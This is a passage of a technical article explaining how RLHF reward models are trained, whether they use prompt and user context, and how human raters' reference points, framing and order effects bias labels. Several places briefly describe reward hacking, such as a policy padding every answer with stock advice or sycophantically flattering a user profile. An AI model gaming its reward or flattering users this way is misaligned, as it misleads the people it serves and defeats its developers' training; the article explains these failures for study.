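# How reward models for human feedback training should handle context, reference points and gaming

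## How a reward model is trained and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind. People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of judgments and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the rest of training adjusts the first model, called the policy, so that its answers earn higher numbers.

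*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to two 2011 papers on learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied much the same recipe to a wide range of requests and produced InstructGPT. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, still treats InstructGPT's three stages as the standard recipe, though RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check the answer and reward the policy if it is correct, so reward models matter most for tasks without such a check.

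### Collecting the choices

The InstructGPT team took most of its prompts from customers trying out earlier models on a test page, and its roughly 40 contractors wrote others. The contractors also wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, its existing language model, to imitate them. This gave a first policy that could follow instructions. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reward model learns from the pairs of answers in each ranking, which range from six pairs for four answers to 36 for nine.

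*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public PRISM dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is, and two models' answers are paired. One answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, says this was true at its last update, and advises the user to check a recent source. The person judging preferred the second answer.

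Asking people to choose between two answers is useful because they can often pick the better one on subjects where they could not have written either. Labellers may also record how much better it is, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course that almost everyone reduces this to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. The choices are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they were mostly judging answers to requests that other people had written, so they had to guess what the writer wanted.

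### From choices to scores

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt x and an answer y, call that number r(x, y). A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects such numbers with choices. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

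P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes one half, large positive numbers come close to 1, and large negative numbers come close to 0. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 2.0 and the Zuma answer a reward of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) = 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. (Real people would presumably be more lopsided about it. The numbers are only for illustration.)

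Training works in the other direction: developers have the choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. For each pair, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0, and the person chose Ramaphosa, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose Zuma, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. In both cases, a training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice the person didn't make. That probability is 0.27 if the person chose Ramaphosa and 0.73 if the person chose Zuma. The scores therefore change very little when the model's prediction was confident and right.

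Adding 5 to both scores makes them 7.0 and 6.0. The difference is still 1.0, so the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. No choice between these two answers could distinguish the new scores from the old ones. Because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, adding 5 to every score for this prompt and subtracting 40 from every score for another would fit the data equally well. Liu and colleagues state this in statistical terms by saying that only reward differences are identifiable.

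The data therefore determine only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. The zero point is arbitrary, so a positive score does not mean that an answer is good. Nor is a poem that scores 3.0 necessarily better of its kind than an explanation of income tax that scores 1.0. One network scores every prompt, so similar prompts will probably get scores on a similar scale, but the loss does not enforce this. Developers who want a meaningful zero have to choose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the summaries written by the Reddit posters averaged 0, and the InstructGPT team did the same with answers written by its contractors. Using a different set of human answers would have moved the zero but left the predicted preferences unchanged.

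### Training the policy on the scores

Once the reward model is trained, the policy writes a complete answer to each prompt, and the reward model gives the whole answer one score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in both OpenAI papers) then adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The InstructGPT team ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

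There is an obvious danger here. The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and outside that range its scores are guesses. A policy that chases the score alone may drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy now gives the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 from its reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one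 kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

The policy that maximises this penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), so β controls how strongly differences in reward affect the policy. Suppose the starting model produced two answers equally often, and their rewards are 2.0 and 1.0. If β is 1, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often. If β is 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often, so a small error in the reward model can make the policy choose the worse answer almost every time. (Adding 5 to both rewards leaves these ratios unchanged, so the arbitrary zero is harmless here, but it can do harm in any scheme that compares scores across prompts.) A strong penalty limits the damage from inaccurate scores, but it also limits what the policy can learn from accurate ones,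 and it does not repair the reward model. The InstructGPT team added the penalty to reduce overoptimisation, which means training so far against an imperfect reward that the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the same formula so that they can fit the policy directly to the human choices. As Liu and colleagues point out, DPO still assumes that each answer has a single underlying score and that the Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices, so any flaws in those assumptions affect DPO too.

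### Three forms of reward model

The reward model in the InstructGPT recipe is what researchers call a scalar model, which scores each answer on its own. For a given prompt and answer, the score is the same whatever the alternatives were. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the limitations of Bradley-Terry. Developers can give a scalar model more context than the prompt. *Omni-Reward* (2025) places the user's preferences and the criteria for the task in a system message, an instruction that comes before the conversation, so the same answer can get different scores for different users.

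A pairwise model reads two answers together and picks the better one. *LitBench* (2025), a study of creative writing, trained one to output a single letter, A or B. Such a model can detect contradictions between the two answers, which a scalar model can't do because it scores each answer separately. However, policy training usually needs a number for each answer. With several candidates, developers can compare them in pairs and combine the results by a vote or a tournament, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes for rankings, but how well an answer does then depends partly on which others it was compared with.

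The remaining form is a language model that writes out its reasons and then gives a score or a verdict. It may read one answer or two. An off-the-shelf chatbot with suitable instructions can do this, though developers also train models specifically to judge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a judge from an ordinary chat model failed, and that training succeeded only when it started from a model that already reasoned at length before answering.

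Written judges often work from a list of criteria, known as a rubric. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a language model writes the criteria for each prompt. The judge reads the question and the answer with one criterion at a time, and replies "yes", "part" or "no". The reward is a weighted total of these replies. For example, if three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the replies are yes, part and no, and "part" counts for half, the answer gets 4 points out of 6. Under the instructions for writing criteria, a policy should not be able to score well through templates, keyword stuffing or length alone. Smaller models may not be able to apply a rubric well, so *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) first trains its judge to match the median verdict of several stronger models. *Open Rubric System* (2026) raises the concern that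 grading one answer at a time makes scores hard to compare between prompts, which is close to the zero-point problem, and applies the criteria to pairs of answers instead.

Published research from 2025 and 2026 uses all three forms. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) still describes a Bradley-Terry-style model as the typical choice in alignment work. *RightDiff* (2026) trained the same small language model on rewards from several sources, including two scalar models, GPT-4o's scores for single answers, and a rubric-based model. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on rubric scores, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. The large laboratories publish little about what they run in production, so their practice is much harder to know.

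It is also unclear which form predicts human choices best. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says judges that write out their assessments tend to trail existing reward models on the standard tests. *Think Twice* (2025) found the opposite. Its reasoning judge averaged 84.2 across three benchmarks, against 78.8 for a leading scalar model, and the paper concludes that scalar models have reached a plateau. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports scores for an eight-billion-parameter scalar model that average 85.8 on the same three benchmarks. Different teams ran these tests, so a gap of a point or two means little, though the Skywork result still casts doubt on the plateau.

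### What a score might depend on

A person's judgment of an answer depends on more than its wording. One factor is context, meaning everything besides the answer that may affect how good it is, including the prompt, the conversation, the user, the stated criteria and earlier results. For example, "Take the stairs" is good advice for a healthy office worker but not for someone on crutches. "Jacob Zuma" was the right answer to the question of who is president of South Africa until February 2018.

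A judgment can also depend on the comparison set, the answers shown together. A flat looks roomy to someone who has just viewed smaller ones. People also judge outcomes against a reference point, the level that separates gains from losses. A 2% pay rise pleases an employee who expected nothing and annoys one who expected 5%. In a reward model, the reference point might be a reference answer, the average of a group of answers or an earlier result.

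Reward hacking, or gaming, is earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A call centre that pays staff by the number of calls they finish will get short calls and unsolved problems. Kaufmann and colleagues mention game-playing agents that quit early to avoid losing points. With language models, gaming can be subtler. The advice to check a recent source was useful in an answer about a sitting president, but a reward model that learned to score that advice highly in every answer would train the policy to add it even when asked for seven times eight.

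A reward model that took more account of the situation could avoid that mistake. It would also give the policy more to exploit, because a policy may be able to influence how the reward model interprets the situation. Which parts of the situation should affect the score, and which can a policy exploit? The candidates are the prompt, the user, the rater, the rival answers, the reference answer and the earlier results.

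## Whether reward models take account of the prompt and the user

A scalar reward model receives both the prompt and the answer, but its training does not force it to use the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. If one answer is polite and accurate and the other is rude and garbled, the model can rank them correctly without using the prompt. It has to learn to use the prompt only when the two answers suit different requests, and such pairs may be rare.

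### Hiding the prompt

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how a reward model's accuracy changes when they delete the context, meaning the earlier conversation and the user's latest message. They trained the reward model in the usual way, starting from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with 161,000 training pairs of replies compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. On pairs held back from training, the model agreed with the recorded choice 72.0% of the time. Accuracy was still 68.5% after they deleted the first 90% of the context, and 61.8% after they deleted the first 97%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

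The 90% figure is less serious than it looks, because the team deleted the end of the context last, and their analysis found that the information needed to judge a reply tends to be there. A person who sees only the last question of a conversation can often tell a good reply from a bad one. The 97% figure is more serious, since by then little remained except the replies.

Dou and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much the model uses each token (a word or piece of a word) when processing another. The model computes the reward from the last token, and only 5% to 22% of that token's attention, depending on the layer, went to the context. Most of the rest went to the markers for the start and end of a text. Language models often put attention on such markers, so this result alone is weak evidence that the model neglects context. The team found stronger evidence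 when they edited a few conversations by hand so that a good reply no longer fitted, and the model still gave those replies fairly high scores.

Their remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the usual training objective. For each pair, training maximises

log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + (β/2)(Z_chosen + Z_rejected) − (γ/2)(J_chosen + J_rejected)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry objective from before. Z is the average strength of the last token's attention to the context, taken over all context tokens and layers before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The objective rewards a larger Z. The model could easily raise Z by concentrating attention on a few tokens, so the objective subtracts J, which measures how unevenly the attention is spread across tokens. The team set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.2. Much of a long conversation is irrelevant to judging the reply, so they also had a language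 model pick out the relevant segments, and calculated Z and J over those only.

Policies trained with AttnRM beat policies trained with the standard reward model, most clearly on summaries of Reddit posts, where they won 62% of comparisons and lost 29%. That fits the explanation, because nobody can judge a summary without the post. On helpfulness the figures were 38% and 22%, with the rest tied. The gain in accuracy on unfamiliar preference data was small, from 58.8% to 60.7% on average. All the experiments used one eight-billion-parameter base model, and neither result directly measures whether AttnRM changes its verdict when a relevant fact in the conversation changes. (Other teams leave attention alone and train on answers paired with the wrong prompt.)

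Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, ran a harsher test on newer models. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each and replaced every prompt with the same instruction, such as "Please respond." With the real prompts, a model's average score for a prompt's answers correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Current reward models therefore do get useful information from the prompt.

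However, answers to the same original prompt still received similar scores without that prompt, so something the answers share, perhaps their subject or length, affected the scores. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which the researchers used as judges. With the real prompts, differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 26% for the human ratings.

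Bradley-Terry training does not correct this, because it doesn't constrain the overall level of each prompt's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models with and without an extra target, the average human rating for each prompt. When they kept the top-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts, the larger model's selection was 0.12 points better with the target, on a scale from 0 to 4. With the target, its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower, at 75.3% against 76.1%. Judging the two versions only by how well they compare answers to the same prompt would therefore have favored the one that was worse at selecting across prompts.

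### Missing context and the error it causes

A prompt may not contain all the information a reward model needs to judge an answer, because people leave things out. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer covering vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada is better for a student in a nutrition class, while one covering sales and the benefits to pizzerias is better for a student entering a business competition. A labeller who sees only the prompt has to guess which answer is better, and so does a reward model trained on the labeller's choices.

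Pitis and colleagues propose making the guess explicit: first identify the context, then judge the answers within it. They show that this splits the reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ_z be the true difference in value between two answers in context z, and p(z) the probability of that context given the prompt. A hat marks the reward model's estimate. If the value of an answer is its average over contexts, then

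Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z and Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z) Δ̂_z

Subtracting the second from the first, and both adding and subtracting Σ p(z) Δ̂_z, gives

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z)(Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ (p(z) − p̂(z)) Δ̂_z

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging the answers once the context is known. The second is the error in inferring the context, which is weighted more heavily where the context strongly affects the verdict.

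Suppose that 80% of the people who send the pizza prompt are in the nutrition class, where the first answer is better by 2, and 20% are in the competition, where it is worse by 2. The true average difference is 1.2. A reward model estimates the two differences as 1.5 and −1 and gives the two groups equal weight, so its average is 0.25 and its error is 0.95. The first part of the bound is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and the second is 1.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The bound is therefore 1.35, which is above the actual error of 0.95. In this case, better information about who is asking would help more than better judgment of essays.

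Adding context does not necessarily reduce the total error, because it can move the difficulty from judging the answers to inferring the context. With no added context, all the error lies in judging the answers. If the context were "the preferred response is the one about vitamin C", judging would be trivial, but inferring that context would be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that contexts between these extremes are useful because one description, such as a user profile, can settle many different comparisons. The bound assumes that the right value is an average over contexts, weighted by how likely they are. Ordinary RLHF doesn't calculate that average. When labellers have different contexts in mind, it tends to favour answers that win often over answers that win by a lot.

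### Pairs that reverse

To test whether models use a stated context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples like the pizza essays. Each pair of answers appears twice, with contexts that reverse which answer is better. A model that ignores the context prefers the same answer both times, so it is right exactly once. It cannot improve its score by judging length, tone or general quality, because the answers are identical in both cases. On ordinary test sets, a model can score well without using the context. On Preference Bench, an earlier set that also supplies criteria, one model scored 95.0% without seeing the criteria and 95.1% with them.

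The context in the new examples is either a criterion, such as the use of nutritional facts and history, or a scenario, such as the nutrition class. People who checked 100 examples agreed with the intended answer at least 95% of the time. The table shows accuracy on these examples and on another team's dataset, Multifaceted Bench, which uses system prompts as the context.

| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
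|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Mistral CARM 7B | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

The models could use context, though they did worse when they had to infer what the person would want from a scenario. The last row shows a version of Mistral RM that Pitis and colleagues trained on the reversal examples. Its near-perfect scores are on test items from the same source as its training data, so its lead on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that the training generalized.

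The models also sometimes ignored context that conflicted with their usual ratings. In one test, the added criterion was to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher. A model that followed it would agree with the original human preferences less than half the time. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, UltraRM still agreed 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% with no added criterion. Agreement fell to 39.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, but only to 51.8% for the retrained model.

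A second criterion described a game of nonsense and called for random ratings, so the ideal agreement was 50%. UltraRM scored 71.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 49.8%. This test is harder to interpret because the criterion also said that the responses should be nonsensical. Llama 3 Instruct 70B scored 28.9% on one dataset, perhaps because it was rewarding the less sensible answer. Following such instructions more closely is also not always better, because a reward model that responds to added text may respond to irrelevant text too. In prefix bias, for example, a short phrase before the prompt changes which response the model prefers.

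Users rarely state their criteria, so Pitis and colleagues tested whether these could be inferred from users' choices. They wrote five imaginary user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. They then had GPT-4 Turbo infer each profile from some of that user's choices, and gave the inferred profile to their retrained reward model. Without a profile, the model predicted 52.8% of the choices. Accuracy rose to 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 69.6% with eight and 76.2% with 32, compared with 80.3% with the original profile. The gains varied widely between users. With 32 choices, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 76.4% for one user but only from 53.0% to 60.5% for another. Real people are presumably less consistent than a language model following a written profile.

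The team also tried adding context to real choices from Chatbot Arena. When GPT-4 guessed the context from the prompt and the two answers, the retrained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. The second figure is partly circular, because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal that choice. Still, the gap suggests that for real users, finding out the context is harder than getting the model to use it.

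### Profiles and criteria in newer models

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with the asker's earlier questions and a list of criteria for what that person wants from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the criteria, giving the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate model at picking the answer that met the criteria, but its accuracy in its best subject area was only 75.94%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat worse.

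Ma and colleagues withheld the user's history in that comparison, so the result doesn't show that the models fail to use information about the user. The team suggests that the models beat chance because personal criteria overlap with what most people like. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, with helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

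In the more informative experiment, Ma and colleagues pasted ten relevant items from the user's history into the prompt, which made reward models less accurate than they were with no history. They then trained a separate planner model to read the history and the question and write down the criteria this user would probably apply. With those criteria in the prompt, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without history. When they gave the true criteria to Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, it agreed with the human ratings about which answer was better for 97.5% of the pairs. A high figure is to be expected, because Gemini had written the answers to meet or avoid exactly those criteria. But the result supports what the Chatbot Arena test suggested, that models can apply clear criteria much better than they can infer them.

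The benchmark also includes five reward models fine-tuned on personal preference data from Chatbot Arena, four of them designed for personalisation. None of the five exceeded 68% in any subject area, and one of the specialised designs, PAL, stayed close to 50%. General-purpose reward models often did better. But this is a hard test for the specialised designs, because some of them are designed to use several choices from each user and the benchmark has only one question per user. Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark predicts how well a reward model will train a policy. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and results after PPO training was 0.37 across six models, higher than for the two older benchmarks they tried but still weak.

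Much recent work supplies the criteria directly, so the reward model does not have to infer them. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines a principle-following reward model as one that takes a principle in ordinary language, a prompt and a set of answers, and scores how well each answer follows the principle. The principle may combine several criteria in order of priority, and the model should handle principles it has never seen. Rubrics also state the criteria, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that policies trained on rubric scores clearly outperformed policies trained on single overall ratings. Some of that gain may come from clearer grading rather than better use of context.

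Someone still has to choose a rubric's criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats a rubric as one sample from the plausible rubrics for a prompt, much as Pitis and colleagues average over possible contexts. It describes reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle guess about which rubric is right. A reward model that adapts to a stated user profile carries a similar risk, because a policy may learn the sycophantic habit of flattering the opinions in the profile.

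### Inferring a person's reward from a few choices

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) presents a model that predicts a person's next choice from some of their past choices instead of a written profile, without any change to its weights. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to pick up a task from examples in its input.

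The method represents each answer as a list of numerical features and assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ that differ from person to person. For each past choice, it subtracts the first answer's features from the second's to get a difference d. It records z = +1 if the person chose the second answer and −1 if they chose the first. Averaging z · d over all the examples gives a vector m, which points towards the features this person tends to choose. For a new pair with difference d_q, the prediction is

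P(second preferred) = σ(mᵀ U d_q)

U is a table of numbers that the model learns from many people during training and then keeps fixed. In effect, it converts m into an estimate of θ.

The average m does not grow in proportion to θ. For a single feature that always differs by 1, the long-run m has a size of 0.46 if θ is 1 and 0.96 if θ is 4. A preference four times as strong produces an average only about twice as large, because the person's choices nearly all go the same way well before θ reaches 4. A U of 2.16, which is right for the first person, would therefore estimate the second person's θ as 2.1 rather than 4. With many features, the errors differ from feature to feature, so the model can also get the direction of a preference wrong. Sun and colleagues prove that for some people this error remains however many examples the model is given.

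They conclude that adaptation from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformers, but their proof shows only that a one-layer model can't recover θ from those choices using one fixed linear conversion, U. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often someone chooses an answer reveals how strongly they prefer it, so ordinary logistic regression would recover θ from enough varied choices.

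Their solution uses the time people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the standard model, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, with random noise, until it reaches one of two thresholds. The average choice divided by the average response time is then exactly twice the difference in reward. Replacing z with this ratio keeps strong preferences from flattening out and lets one fixed U work for everyone.

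In simulations with GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019), adding response times raised the accuracy of predicted choices from 69.4% to 87.5% for kinds of people absent from training, but lowered it slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%, for people like those in training. On a real dataset in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, accuracy for unfamiliar people with 16 examples was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them.

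Neither experiment used written answers. Someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading, so response time might reflect length more than preference. The theory also averages over many people who share the same reward, but a new chatbot user is only one person. Sun and colleagues accept that response times may be hard to collect reliably and suggest looking for other signals of preference strength.

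### Separating preferences from what the context changes

Sun and colleagues infer all of a person's weights from scratch, using examples. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that much of this effort is unnecessary because people's preferences often stay the same while the situation changes. Their example is a robot arm in a kitchen, which can pass over the stove when it is off but should keep away when it is hot. The owner values safety equally in both cases, but distance from the stove affects safety only when the stove is hot.

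The method starts with features that people can name, such as distance from the stove or the angle of a cup, each scaled from 0 to 1. For each feature, a small neural network takes the feature's value and the full state of the scene, and outputs an adjusted value, which the researchers call a calibrated feature. When the stove is off, a well-trained network gives every distance from it the same value. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features, and the weights represent the person's lasting preferences, such as how much they care about heat compared with spills.

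Training has two stages. In the first, the robot shows a person two scenes and asks which better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that the scenes are equal, which teaches the network when a feature stops mattering. Each network is fitted to these answers using a Bradley-Terry model. In the second stage, the person says which of two scenes they prefer overall, and these answers set the weights. If the person's priorities change later, only the second stage needs repeating.

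With simulated users, the method needed about a tenth as many overall preferences as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With only five to ten overall preferences, it was up to 15% more accurate. Its advantage was smaller when context affected all three features in a scene. The simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes, so these results do not test whether real preferences have that structure.

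Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach the robot how a utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat should affect the distances it keeps. The participants rated the calibrated features well above the original ones, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers per feature. Six of the 12 wanted roughly the same relationship between sharpness and distance from a person, while the other six described five different ones. How context changes a feature therefore depends partly on the person, so a network trained on one person's answers may not suit another.

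The main obstacle to using this with language models is that it needs named features, which a rubric could supply. A labeller could compare how well two answers meet one criterion, such as caution about drug doses, when the user is a nurse and when they are a worried parent. Separate questions could then establish how much caution matters compared with brevity. This would work only if the context changes what a criterion requires but not what the person cares about, but Sun and colleagues expect people's goals to shift as well.

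## What human raters measure an outcome against

A reward model trained on people's choices inherits the reference point they used when choosing, and a small change in the question can shift that reference point. Psychologists found such shifts in choices about money and lotteries long before anyone collected labels to train AI.

### Gains, losses and the point between them

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave two groups the same choice, described differently. The first group imagined that they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds and had to choose between a certain extra 500 and an even chance of an extra 1,000 or nothing more. In that group, 84% took the certain 500. The second group imagined that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. In that group, 69% gambled. In both groups,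 the certain option left people with 1,500 and the gamble left them with either 1,000 or 2,000. People who cared only about how much they ended up with should have chosen the same way in both.

Kahneman and Tversky explained the difference with a value function that has three properties. First, it measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which here was the money already in hand. It also has diminishing sensitivity, so the step from 100 to 200 matters more than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. The third property is loss aversion: a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they fitted a formula to people's choices:

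v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of x

For the first group, the certain 500 is worth 237 and an even chance of 1,000 is worth half of 437, or 218, so the certain option has the higher value. For the second group, the certain loss is worth −534 and the gamble −491, so the gamble has the higher value. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but that doesn't change either result. Loss aversion appears when the same outcome falls on different sides of the reference point. A bonus of 300 is a gain of 100, worth 58, to someone who expected 200, but a loss of 100, worth −129, to someone who expected 400.

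The Bradley-Terry model has no term for the reference point. A labeller who has just read fifty polished answers may mark down a clumsy sentence that another labeller, fresh from fifty bad answers, wouldn't notice. The reward model receives both labels as evidence about the sentence. (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a training method named after the pair, does put a value function of this kind into the loss.)

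### Framing, anchoring, order and reversals

Wording alone can change the reference point. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

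Judgments can also shift towards a number that people know is irrelevant, an effect called anchoring. For *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A labeller who scores answers from 0 to 100 could be anchored by the first score of the day or by the slider's starting position.

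Order also affects people's judgments. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Solomon Asch read people a list of traits that began with "intelligent" and "industrious" and ended with "stubborn" and "envious". Other people heard the same list backwards and formed a worse impression of the person. Early information had more influence in that study, but late information can also have more influence. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Correcting for order therefore requires measuring the direction of its effect in the task at hand.

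Changing how people respond can even reverse their preference. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs of bets such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. People often chose the safer bet but then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when naming a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing. Developers collect both ratings and choices from labellers, and the two may not agree.

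### Order and ratings in HelpSteer2-Preference

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released a dataset that contains both ratings of individual answers and comparisons between answers. Three to five annotators read each prompt with two answers. They rated each answer on a five-point scale, then recorded which was better and by how much. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

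Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. Annotators may have favoured the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The separate helpfulness ratings have a similar gap, 39.3% against 33.9%, but annotators had both answers in front of them when they gave those ratings, so reading order could have affected them too. Showing every pair in both orders to different people would help distinguish the two explanations.

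If the order of the answers is random, raters' bias towards the second answer only makes the labels noisier for a scalar reward model. A pairwise model could learn to favour the second answer. As a precaution, Wang and colleagues trained theirs on each pair in both orders.

The ratings and choices mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. But in 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same rating, the annotators still preferred one overall. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choices capture finer distinctions than ratings. Some of these preferences probably come from how the team processed the labels. They kept the three most similar labels for each task, and annotators could not call a tie. If five people guessed at random between "Response 1 is slightly better" and "Response 2 is slightly better",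 at least three would agree, and the procedure would keep three matching labels. The agreement statistic has the same weakness, because it rose from 0.49 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, after the team removed outlying labels and the tasks on which people disagreed most.

### Labels with no stable preference behind them

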